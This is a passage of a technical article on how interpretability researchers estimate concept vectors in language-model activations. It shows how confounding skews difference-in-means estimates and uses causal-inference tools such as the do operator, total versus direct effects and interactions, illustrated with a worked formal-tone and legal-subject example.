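# Estimating the Causal Effect of a Concept as a Direction in a Model's Activation Space

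## Concept directions, reference examples and the confounding problem

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a human-readable property, such as formal tone or truthfulness, inside a neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, usually obtain one from labelled examples. They run inputs with and without the property through the network, record its internal state on each, and compare the averages. They then use the vector to detect the property in new inputs, to push a model's output towards it, or to estimate how much it matters to a decision. These uses all assume that the vector represents the property it is named after. But formal texts differ from casual ones in more than tone. For example, they are more often about law, and the comparison of averages includes that difference too. Causal inference, the branch of statistics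 that separates what a factor changes from what merely accompanies it, has long dealt with the same problem in medicine and the social sciences, and many of its methods also apply to neural networks.

### Activations and the feature map

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position using information from other positions. After the last layer, a final step assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens yields 3,200 activation vectors, one for each layer at each position.

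Comparing whole texts requires one vector per text. The feature map φ assigns each input x a vector φ(x), usually the activations at a chosen layer and token position. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used LLaMA-2-13B's layer 15 activations over the punctuation mark at the end of simple true and false statements. They had first copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one to find where the swap changed the model's true-or-false answer. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) instead averaged activations over all of a story's tokens after the first 50. The choice of tokens can affect which texts get similar vectors. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together, whether true or false.

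### Why a direction?

A concept here is a property of an input that a person can name and label, written C, with C=1 when it is present and C=0 when it is absent. The expectation that a concept corresponds to a direction in an activation space of several thousand dimensions owes much to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so adding a single "gender" vector to one word of each pair gave approximately the vector for the other.

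The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the claim that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. That wording goes back to Elhage and colleagues (2022). *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025 alone. It distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Days of the week and months of the year, for example, lie on a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version has plenty of support, including directions for movie-review sentiment and the latitude of places, but it is almost impossible to refute because it allows for features that are not directions.

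Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. A study of a small model that plays the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers applied to its activations distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which could have been taken as evidence against linearity. When the labels were changed to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. The linear representation hypothesis is false as a universal law, but it often holds well enough to work with for a particular concept at a particular layer. The difference between two average activation vectors is a vector whether or not the hypothesis holds. If it does hold, we can hope that this one vector describes the concept across many inputs, and not just on average.

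### From classifiers to differences in means

Labelled examples became the usual source of concept directions through work on image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To find the vector for stripes, an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. The network needs no retraining, and the concept need not be among the categories it was built to recognise. Some of their experiments used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine.

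Kim and colleagues used the vector to measure how much a concept influences a network's output. For a picture of a zebra, they tested whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise if the picture's activations moved a tiny step along the "striped" vector. This sensitivity is the directional derivative ∇h(φ(x))·v, where v is the concept vector and h is the readout, the part of the model that turns the feature vector into an output. Their summary measure, the TCAV score, is the share of zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. Since even a random set of pictures yields some vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose scores were not consistent across runs. This guards against chance results but not against confounding by a property that accompanies stripes in every batch.

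With language models the emphasis shifted to steering, i.e. adding a multiple of the concept vector to the activations while the model runs. The methods grew simpler as well. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt, and Contrastive Activation Addition extends the recipe to many such pairs. By the time of *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), the difference in means was a widely used technique:

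v = (mean of φ(x) over examples with C=1) − (mean of φ(x) over examples with C=0)

The labelled examples that enter these averages form the reference dataset.

Marks and Tegmark give a geometric reason to prefer the difference in means to a trained classifier. When the directions for truth and some other feature are not at right angles, logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, finds a direction tilted away from the other feature because this separates the examples more cleanly. The difference in means avoids this tilt if the other feature varies independently of truth. In their experiments, it classified about as accurately as the alternatives, and interventions along it had more effect on the model's outputs. *Diff in means*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, shows that adding the difference in means to the activations raises the output of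 every linear predictor that does better than a constant guess at the labels, and that no other vector of the same length guarantees a larger increase.

Language models can now write the example texts cheaply, which has removed most of the labour. Scherbakov and colleagues had them write about two million short stories in matched pairs, one expressing a concept and one its opposite, and extracted vectors for 1,036 concept pairs. The stories cost roughly $500. The researchers use the vectors for reading (comparing the activations on a new text with a vector to see how strongly the concept is present) and for steering. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to argue that it was better than rival systems. Its answer began with an offer to describe its own limitations when it was steered towards "intellectual honesty about limits", and included the claim "I am the ultimate genius" when it was steered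 the opposite way.

### Confounding and the do notation

The problem with the geometric argument is its assumption that other features vary independently of the concept. A confounder is a property that influences both whether the concept is present and what the feature vector is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, whose occasional, unnoticed potassium deficiency makes her likely both to eat a banana on her way to work and to get a migraine. Bananas have no effect on her migraines. Suppose she has the deficiency on 200 mornings out of 1,000, and that she eats a banana 90% of the time and gets a migraine 90% of the time when she has it, but only 10% of the time for each when she doesn't. She then eats a banana on 260 mornings, 180 of them with the deficiency, and gets a migraine on 170 of the 260, or about 65%. Only 20 of the 740 mornings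 without a banana come with the deficiency, and the migraine rate on those 740 mornings is about 12%. Someone who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that bananas cause her migraines.

If somebody else gives Cheryl a banana every morning, whatever her potassium level, she has a migraine on 26% of days, because her potassium deficiency is as common as before. If they never give her one, the figure is still 26%. Judea Pearl's do notation distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. P(migraine | banana) is the probability of a migraine on mornings when Cheryl happens to eat a banana, here 65%. P(migraine | do(banana)) is the probability when someone else makes her eat one, here 26%. The do operator cuts the link between the banana and its usual causes and leaves everything else in place. For a concept, do(C=1) likewise means making the concept present in an input, regardless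 of what would ordinarily determine it, without altering the properties that influence it.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, applied this distinction to concept explanations with a simple experiment. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Because they had drawn the pictures, they could intervene exactly, changing a bar's colour and nothing else. The network's prediction did not change, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible. When colours were balanced across the two orientations, the score matched the true effect, indicating that colour was irrelevant. Goyal and colleagues attributed the earlier false result to the correlation between colour and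 orientation. This could happen because, if most of the pictures that define "green" show vertical bars, the vector for green also points from horizontal to vertical, and orientation does affect the network's prediction.

The same fault occurs when steering language models. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and drew two equally large sets of examples. One set kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic cluster. They computed each concept's steering vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from that concept's mean. On the skewed set, the cosine between this vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The steering score fell from 0.565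 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic, rather than some other defect of the skewed set, caused the drop.

Both of these teams planted their confounder, but in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) it arose from an ordinary way of sorting examples. The task there is to judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The vector is meant to capture sound reasoning, and is computed as the difference in means between cases of success and cases of failure. When the failures fall mostly in one answer class, this difference is close to the difference between the two answers, and steering with it can push the model towards one label. Using a principal component of the same contrasts instead led to the same collapse towards one label, because the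 problem was in the examples.

### A running example

An example with 100 texts, small enough to check by hand, shows how the contamination arises. The concept C is formal tone, and the property Z is legal subject matter, with Z=1 for texts about law. Subject influences tone here, so a person writing about law is more likely to write formally.

| | Legal (Z=1) | Not legal (Z=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
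| Formal (C=1) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Casual (C=0) | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Let the feature vector have just two coordinates:

φ = C·(2, 0) + Z·(0, 3) + noise

Formal tone adds 2 to the first coordinate, legal subject matter adds 3 to the second, and the noise has mean zero, so it drops out of the calculation on average. Of the 50 formal texts 40 are legal, a share of 0.8, and their mean feature vector is (2, 0.8 × 3) = (2, 2.4). Among the casual texts the legal share is 0.2, and the mean is (0, 0.2 × 3) = (0, 0.6). The difference in means is therefore

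(2, 2.4) − (0, 0.6) = (2, 1.8).

The first coordinate of the difference in means is correct, but the second comes entirely from legal subject matter. It equals 3 × (0.8 − 0.2), the effect of a legal subject times the difference between the two groups' shares of legal texts. If an editor rewrote all 100 texts in a formal tone and then all 100 in a casual tone without changing their subjects, half the texts would be legal in both versions. The second coordinate would average 1.5 in both, and only the first would change. An interventional concept vector should recover that change, (2, 0). The difference in means points about 42 degrees away from it.

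An error of this size makes the vector unreliable for reading, steering and measuring sensitivity. If each text is scored for tone by the dot product of its features with (2, 1.8), a formal text on a non-legal subject, at (2, 0), scores 4, while a casual text about law, at (0, 3), scores 5.4 and so counts as more formal. Any cut-off between those scores sorts the texts by subject alone, though it would still label the tone of 80 texts in 100 correctly, noise aside. In steering, adding the vector once makes a text formal but also moves it 60% of the way from non-legal to legal. And if some output of the model, such as its tendency to append a legal disclaimer, depended only on the second coordinate, the sensitivity along this vector would be positive for every text. The TCAV score would then be 1.0 even though the true effect of tone was zero, as with the coloured bars.

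The guarantee that supports using the difference in means does not protect against this confounding, because it covers every linear predictor that beats a constant guess at the labels. In these data, a detector of legal subject matter predicts formality better than a constant guess, so adding (2, 1.8) raises its output too. EleutherAI notes that a model may rely on a concept that correlates with the labelled one but is not identical to it.

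More texts would not help either. With 10,000 in the same proportions, the noise would shrink and the estimate would get closer to (2, 1.8). Scherbakov and colleagues found that vectors from two halves of their stories had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This shows that chance has little influence on the direction, but it does not rule out confounding, because two halves of a confounded dataset would agree just as closely.

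## Which causal effect the vector should measure

A difference in means estimates the observational difference

E[φ | C=1] − E[φ | C=0],

where E[φ | C=1] is the average feature vector of texts that happen to have the concept. The interventional concept vector is

E[φ | do(C=1)] − E[φ | do(C=0)],

the average change in the features when someone sets the concept from absent to present and leaves its causes alone. In the running example, the observational difference is (2, 1.8) and the interventional concept vector is (2, 0). Medical statisticians define the average effect of a treatment in the same way, with a patient's outcome in place of φ. The interventional concept vector applies this standard causal notation to feature vectors, one coordinate at a time.

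*ICON decomposition* (2026) also applies the do operator to a network's hidden layer, but it measures the share of the layer's variance that a concept accounts for. This share indicates how much the concept matters to the representation, but it has no direction, so it can't be used for steering.

The observational and interventional differences agree when nothing influences both the concept and the features. The simulations in *ICON decomposition* include concepts that affect an image but have no causes of their own, and for these the difference in means gives the causal effect. Balancing the data can also make the two differences agree. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) computes what it calls an interventional effect as a difference in means over a balanced test set, which is valid if the balancing covers every property that matters.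 With 25 texts in each cell of the running example's table, the difference in means would be (2, 0).

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers should state their estimand, the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. An estimator is a procedure that approximates this quantity from data. Here the estimand is the interventional concept vector, and the difference in means is one possible estimator of it, possibly a bad one.

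### Changing the process, the text or the activations

"Changing the concept" can mean changing the process that produces texts, editing a text that already exists, or altering the network's activations. These three experiments can give different answers.

To change the process, a publisher might tell a random half of its contributors to write formally and the other half to write casually. The contributors still choose their own subjects, examples and length, so the comparison includes every later decision the required tone influences. The result is an average for this publisher's contributors. Because the effect depends on the process that generates the inputs, Goyal and colleagues label their expectations with g, which stands for that process. Photographing streets with and without cars is one such process, and pasting a fixed picture of a car onto existing photographs is another. The effect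 of "car" on a network may differ between the two.

An editor, by contrast, starts from one casual text x and writes a formal version x′ with the same subject and facts. The researcher can run the network on both versions, so the difference φ(x′) − φ(x) is exact. The uncertainty is whether the editor changed only the tone. The CEBaB benchmark, by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), contains restaurant reviews edited in this way. Averaging over many such pairs gives the effect of tone with the subject held constant, so it leaves out any influence tone would have had on the choice of subject.

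Steering shifts the features by a chosen multiple of v without changing the text, whatever v represents. It can show that moving the features along v affects the output, but not that v is the change that formal writing produces. If the model is steered with (2, 1.8), a rater who checks only for formality would report a success and miss the shift towards law. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures the effect of moving along v as the change in the probability that the model assigns to tokens expressing the concept in words.

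Some networks compute their predictions from a layer of concept scores. A researcher can overwrite the score for "formal" and see whether the prediction changes. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that this assumes the input determines the concept score and the score determines the output, whereas Goyal and colleagues assume that the concept determines the input. Overwriting the score tests how the network uses its own estimate of formality, not how formal writing affects the network.

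### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the evidence they require. The first level, association, is about whether two things occur together. The second, intervention, is about what happens on average when somebody changes one of them. The third, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support claims at a higher one.

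Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from the activations at some layer, this is evidence of association: the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this is evidence from an intervention that the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the result extends to new kinds of attack. At the counterfactual level, researchers take one prompt that got past the model's defences and ask which change in the activations would have made the model refuse it.

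Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use by convention without intending a causal claim, so it is better evidence of loose language than of false results.

The difference in means measures association, the interventional concept vector measures the effect of an intervention on the concept, and the change that formal tone would make to one particular text is a counterfactual. Steering is also an intervention, but on the activations instead of the concept, and researchers measure its effect on the output. A successful steering experiment therefore supports the claim that adding v makes the answers more formal, but not the claim that formal writing shifts the activations by v. Joshi and colleagues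 call a working steering vector a control handle. It may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. They would want further evidence, such as success on other kinds of input, before concluding that the model has an internal variable for the concept.

Pearl's method computes a counterfactual in three steps. In the running example, a casual text about law might have features (0.3, 3.1). The first step infers the text's noise. The formula φ = C·(2, 0) + Z·(0, 3) + noise attributes (0, 3) to the text's subject, which leaves (0.3, 0.1) as noise. The second step sets C to 1. The third recomputes the features with the same subject and noise, which gives (2.3, 3.1). This calculation requires a formula that holds for the individual text and the assumption that its noise would have stayed the same, neither of which the average effect requires.

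### Total and direct effects

The answer (2, 0) depends on the assumption that a text's subject influences its tone. Suppose instead that a writing platform assigns the tone and contributors then choose a subject. Of those asked for a formal text, 80% write about law, compared with 20% of those asked for a casual one. Legal subject matter is now a mediator, a property that the concept changes and that in turn changes the feature vector.

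| | Subject influences tone | Tone influences subject |
|---|---|---|
| Share of legal texts under do(C=1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share of legal texts under do(C=0) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| E[φ \| do(C=1)] | (2, 1.5) | (2, 2.4) |
| E[φ \| do(C=0)] | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.6) |
| Interventional concept vector | (2, 0) | (2, 1.8) |
| Difference in means | (2, 1.8) | (2, 1.8) |

When tone influences subject, the difference in means is correct, and a researcher who "corrected" it for subject matter would introduce an error.

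No statistic computed from the texts, however many there are, can show which account is true, because both accounts produce the same counts. If the subject comes first, half of the 100 texts are about law and 80% of those are formal, which makes 40 formal legal texts. If the tone comes first, half are formal and 80% of those are about law, which again makes 40. The counts for the other three combinations of subject and tone match too. Researchers can distinguish the accounts if they know how people wrote the texts, or they can run an experiment that assigns tones at random. If subject influences tone, 50% of the texts will be about law whichever tone is assigned. If tone influences subject, the share will be 80% among the formal texts and 20% among the others.

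The total effect of a concept includes everything that changes as a consequence of it. The direct effect excludes whatever passes through the mediators that the researcher names. Holding the subject at some value z, it is

E[φ | do(C=1, Z=z)] − E[φ | do(C=0, Z=z)].

In the running example, the direct effect is (2, 0) for both legal and non-legal texts, under both accounts. If formal tone changed the features more in legal texts than in others, each subject would have its own direct effect, and the researcher would have to choose one or decide how to average them.

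The interventional concept vector is a total effect, because it sets only the concept and lets the consequences follow. It is the right quantity for finding out how the platform's requests for formal texts affect a model's activations. Steering a model towards formality without drawing it towards law requires the direct effect, (2, 0), even if tone influences subject.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, argue for total effects because direct effects depend on which concepts the analyst lists. For example, a person's youth affects the output of a classifier that judges age from photographs. If youth is the only concept on the list, its whole effect is direct. If the analyst adds grey hair and glasses, part of the effect becomes indirect. If the list includes every visible sign of age, the direct effect of youth is zero,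 although neither the photographs nor the classifier has changed. The total effect is the same in all three cases.

The choice made a moderate difference in one of their experiments. The researchers studied young women without makeup whom a classifier had labelled unattractive, and estimated the probability that adding makeup would reverse the label. The probability was 0.41 when makeup could also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.35 when those features stayed fixed.

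Total effects are stable when the list of concepts changes, but they may still vary from one setting to another. On a medical website, contributors asked for a formal text might write about clinical trials instead of law. The second coordinate of the total effect would then be zero, while the direct effect of tone could well remain (2, 0). This is a reason to prefer the direct effect for a vector that researchers will use on texts from many sources.

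Researchers can also trace indirect effects inside a network. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) studies networks that reserve a separate slot in their representation for each concept. It estimates how much each slot changes the output when a different concept changes. If the slot for an inactive concept carries any of this effect, the network has mixed the concepts together.

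### Effects on the output

Much of the earlier work defines its target by the model's output. The causal concept effect (CaCE) of Goyal and colleagues is

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C=1)] − E[f(x) | do(C=0)],

where f(x) = h(φ(x)) is the output that the readout h computes from the features. The intervention is the same as for the interventional concept vector, and only the measured quantity differs. In the bar experiment, colour had a CaCE of zero, but it may still have changed the activations at earlier layers. Likewise, when subject influences tone in the running example, an output that depends only on the second coordinate has a CaCE of zero for tone, although the interventional concept vector is (2, 0). A concept can thus have a large effect on a representation without affecting a particular output.

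Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, estimate effects on a text classifier without writing any counterfactual texts. Their main example is a classifier of sentiment in news articles. Its decisions may depend on the writer's adjectives and on the politician being discussed, who also influences which adjectives the writer chooses. To isolate the effect of the adjectives, they give a copy of the language model BERT extra training so that its representation loses information about adjectives but keeps information about the politician. They then average the classifier's output probabilities under the original and altered representations, and sum the absolute differences across classes. If the average probabilities of three classes go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

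This effect differs slightly from CaCE, which Goyal and colleagues define by comparing inputs with the concept to inputs without it. Feder and colleagues compare texts as they are with an approximation of the same texts as if the concept had never existed. In the running example, only half the texts are formal, so removing formality would change only half of them. For an output equal to the first coordinate, the average change would be 1, whereas the CaCE is 2. Their method also replaces φ with a new feature map, so the difference between a text's old and new representations is not a shift within one activation space and does not supply a concept vector.

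Bjøru and colleagues choose a counterfactual target, the probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that adding a concept would have produced a given output, among inputs that lack the concept and for which the classifier does not give that output. Their framework combines a causal model of the concepts, a generator that turns concept values into inputs, and the classifier under study. Setting a concept also changes its consequences. They tested the framework on CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Among people without grey hair whom the classifier judged to be young, giving them grey hair changed the judgement to "old" with a probability of 0.58 for men and 0.18 for women. The researchers acknowledge that the generator's grey-haired faces were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the result.

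They also compared their measure with TCAV scores. For women whom a second classifier judged unattractive, the TCAV score for arched eyebrows was 0.995, which suggests that arched eyebrows influence nearly all of these judgements. Yet among the young women in this group, adding arched eyebrows reversed the judgement with a probability of only 0.034. Part of the gap arises because TCAV counts any positive sensitivity, however small, while sufficiency requires the judgement to flip. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts may also have inflated the TCAV score.

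Counterfactual targets need stronger assumptions than averages do. Suppose again that tone influences subject, and consider 100 contributors. When the platform requests a casual text, 20 of them write about law, and when it requests a formal one, 80 do. If all of the first 20 also write about law when asked for a formal text, then 60 of the 80 who wrote about something else would switch to law. If none of the 20 do, all 80 would switch. The probability that a casual, non-legal text would have been about law if the platform had requested a formal one is therefore between 75% and 100%, even though the average effect is exactly (2, 1.8). Bjøru and colleagues report intervals for such cases. For one photograph, the probability that the classifier would have judged the person old, had she been old, was 0.121 under their chosen model, and between 0.121 and 0.138 across all the models that fitted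 the data. Their intervals were narrow, but they warn that intervals for rare observations can stretch from 0 to 1. The interventional concept vector avoids this difficulty because it is a difference between two averages.

### Concepts that are hard to change alone

A common objection is that do(C=1) has no clear meaning for many concepts. Goyal and colleagues and Feder and colleagues both assume that one can change a single concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when concepts exclude one another. For example, turning a limerick into a sonnet also means it is no longer a limerick.

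Other concepts allow too many interventions. To remove a politician from an article, an editor could delete the name, but Feder and colleagues expect that a classifier could still identify the politician from the rest of the text. The editor could substitute another politician, but the article's topics would probably have to change too. Each intervention may affect the activations differently, so "the effect of mentioning this politician" has no single value until someone specifies the intervention.

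Distinguishing total from direct effects answers part of the objection. A total effect does not require everything else to stay fixed. If choosing a politician also determines the topics, the new topics are consequences of that choice and belong in the total effect. The causes of the concept must stay as they were, but this is a weaker condition, and randomly assigning the concept satisfies it.

When several interventions are possible, researchers can specify which one they mean. Suppose one editor makes texts formal by changing only the wording, and the interventional concept vector is (2, 0). Another editor follows the instruction "make it read like an official document" and turns a third of the non-legal texts into legal ones. The share of legal texts rises from one half to two thirds, and the vector becomes (2, 0.5), about 14 degrees away. Each vector is correct for its procedure. If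 reasonable procedures produce very different vectors, the word "formal" is too vague to name a single effect, and the researcher should choose a narrower concept. Specifying the procedure answers the objection, but the researcher can then claim only that the vector measures the effect of one particular way of making texts formal.

Neither reply helps when two properties never vary separately. Joshi and colleagues point out that if every observed change affects both sentiment and topic, researchers cannot identify a separate representation of either from the data. If all the formal texts in the running example were about law and all the casual ones were not, the difference in means would be (2, 3), and no analysis of those texts could divide it between tone and subject. A researcher could report it as the joint effect of both properties, or obtain texts in which one changes without the other.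 Such texts are easy to write for tone and legal subject matter, so a different sample would solve the problem. But no text can be a contract without being a legal text, so the effect of being a contract with legal subject matter held absent is undefined.

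## Choosing the feature map

The interventional concept vector is a difference between two averages of φ, so changing φ changes the quantity to be estimated. For example, formal tone has one vector at layer 10 and another at layer 20, and both can be correct. But only some feature maps give a vector that steers the model well or describes the concept across many texts.

### Layer

Researchers who want to steer a model often pick a middle layer, or try several and keep the best. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests whether a measurement that takes little compute can replace this search. The measurement, linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the correct next token at a given layer. The logit lens applies the model's final step directly to an intermediate layer's activations, skipping the remaining layers.

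Accessibility did not significantly predict which of the earlier prompt families would steer well, and those families differed in format and number of answers. Billa then built 25 families with a consistent template, two possible answers each, and about 22 items per answer. For each of these families, Billa subtracted the mean activation for prompts with one answer from the mean for prompts with the other, added the difference to the model's activations, and recorded how much the probability of the target answer rose. Across 24 of these families, the rank correlation between a family's peak accessibility and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Across the layers of a single model, the correlation between accessibility and steering effect was 0.63 to 0.92.

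Some of this agreement comes from depth, since accessibility and steering effects both rise towards the later layers. In five families on Gemma-2-2B, the pooled correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after adjusting for depth (the second figure is an ordinary correlation, not a rank correlation). Families with no accessibility also had almost no steering effect, which raises the correlation across families. Among families above 10% accessibility, the correlation was only about 0.5 on two smaller models, but 0.84 or more on three others. One exception was gender, which had an accessibility of 0.50 but hardly steered because the target word "she" already had a probability of about 0.4. All the tests used single-token answers, so they are weaker evidence about diffuse properties such as tone.

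A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. On Gemma-2-2B, logistic regression could identify the answer group with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. When Billa tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris, steering at the middle layer also failed, but steering at layer 22 of 26 worked. For refusal in a small Llama model, however, steering at the middle layer worked well enough.

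An early-layer vector can still be an accurate measurement. Formal writing may change the activations at layer 3 by exactly the estimated amount, even if adding that amount there has little effect on the output. A strong steering effect also doesn't show that a late-layer vector is free of confounding. Accessibility is a sensible way to shortlist layers for steering, but a researcher who wants to know how tone changes the representation should report results for several layers.

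### Token position and pooling

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) follows a common practice and records the activation at the last token of each prompt. In models that process text from left to right, this is the only position where the activation can depend on the whole text. But it also depends heavily on the last token. If the formal version of a letter ends in "faithfully" and the casual one in "cheers", part of the difference between their feature vectors comes from those two words. Ending every text with the same token, such as a full stop, avoids this.

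Averaging over tokens makes the vector less dependent on any one word, but it dilutes local effects. Suppose a formal greeting changes the activation at one position by (20, 0) and leaves the others unchanged. In a text of 10 tokens the average changes by (2, 0), and in a text of 100 tokens by (0.2, 0). The pooled vector therefore depends on the lengths of the texts in the reference dataset. Length can also be a confounder if it influences both the label and the activations. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose names, nouns and dates that split into the same number of tokens, so that shifts in position cannot affect their comparisons.

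Researchers sometimes apply a vector at token positions where they did not measure it. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) learns one vector per layer from last-token activations, then adds it at every token position. This does change the models' behaviour, but a concept's effect at the last token may differ from its effect at other positions. Researchers who call such a vector an estimate of the concept's effect should state which position the estimate holds for.

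### Centring and scaling

Subtracting the same constant vector from every activation does not change the interventional concept vector, because the constant cancels in the difference. It does matter when a researcher reads a concept from activations by their cosine similarity with the concept vector. Arora and colleagues found that activations grow substantially with depth and that most of the growth comes from their shared mean. A large shared mean gives all texts similar scores.

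In the running example, adding (0, 30) to every feature vector moves a formal non-legal text to (2, 30) and a casual one to (0, 30). Their cosines with (2, 0) are 0.07 and 0, which are hard to tell apart in practice. After subtracting the mean of all 100 texts, (1, 31.5), the two become (1, −1.5) and (−1, −1.5), with cosines of 0.55 and −0.55. The researcher must subtract one common mean, because centring the formal and casual texts separately would remove the effect of tone.

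Rescaling a concept vector can discard the size of the concept's effect. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) rescales each concept vector to length one and chooses its sign by correlation with the labels. This is convenient for steering, where the user sets the strength separately, but it turns both (2, 0) and (0.02, 0) into (1, 0), so the result no longer shows whether the effect is large or tiny. A researcher estimating a causal effect should keep the vector's original length at least until they have reported that length.

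Dividing every activation by its own length is a bigger change, because the divisor differs from text to text. Suppose we add (0, 3) to every feature vector. Before the division, formal tone adds (2, 0) to every text's vector. The division makes this effect depend on the subject, so that formal tone adds about (0.55, −0.17) for a non-legal text and about (0.32, −0.05) for a legal one.

### When one vector is enough

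For a single vector to describe the concept everywhere, the concept's contribution must simply add to the contributions of other properties, so that its direct effect is the same whatever their values. The other properties can affect φ in any way they like, however curved, provided they do not alter what the concept adds. The running example has met this condition so far. It fails if the features include an interaction, a term that appears only when two properties occur together:

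φ = C·(2, 0) + Z·(0, 3) + C·Z·(0, 4) + noise

| | Legal (Z=1) | Not legal (Z=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal (C=1) | (2, 7) | (2, 0) |
| Casual (C=0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Effect of formal tone | (2, 4) | (2, 0) |

Half of the 100 texts are about law, so the average effect is (2, 2). This is the correct interventional concept vector for these texts as a whole, but it points 18 degrees away from the effect in legal texts and 45 degrees away from the effect in the others. If only 10% of texts were about law, the average would be (2, 0.4), even though the effect of formal tone on each text would be unchanged. The difference in means is worse. With 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the casual ones about law, it is (2, 5), which overstates the second coordinate even for legal texts.

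Removing confounding would turn (2, 5) into (2, 2), but no adjustment of the averages can make one vector fit both groups. The researcher can report two vectors, or state which mix of texts the average applies to. Estimating the effect separately within each subject shows whether either is necessary.

Arora and colleagues studied a task that depends mostly on interactions. The prompt gives an interval between two months, A and B, and asks for the month that lies the same interval after a third, C. For example, if A is January, B is March and C is May, the answer is July. They varied the three months independently, so none could confound another, and expressed the last-token activation of Llama-3.1-8B as the exact sum of an overall mean, a main effect for each month, an interaction for each pair and a three-way interaction. The main effect of January as the first month is the average activation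 over all prompts that begin with January, minus the overall mean. An interaction is what remains of the average activation for a combination of months after subtracting the overall mean and all the simpler terms for those months.

The same split applies to the table above if each cell has equal weight. The overall mean is (1, 2.5). The main effect of tone is (1, 1) for formal texts and (−1, −1) for casual ones, and the difference between these is the average effect, (2, 2). The interaction is (0, 1) for formal legal texts and casual non-legal ones, and (0, −1) for the other two cells. It makes the effect in each group differ from the average effect.

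In the months task, removing the interaction between A and B reduced the model's accuracy most around layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, the three-way interaction mattered most. When the researchers kept only the overall mean and the three-way term at these later layers, the model did better than with its full activations. They suggest that the other terms may interfere with the final computation. The other two pairwise interactions also had a clear geometric structure, but removing them made little difference.

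A concept vector for "the first month is January" would miss all of this, because it averages over the other two months and the interactions cancel. But when Arora and colleagues grouped the prompts by the interval from A to B, or by the correct answer, differences in means did steer the model at the corresponding layers. A better choice of concept can make a single direction work, as it did when the Othello pieces were labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The months task is an extreme case, since its answer depends entirely on the combination, so it doesn't show that interactions are as large for tone. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly, from 12³ = 1,728 for three months to 20,736 for four.

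### Angles and the inner product

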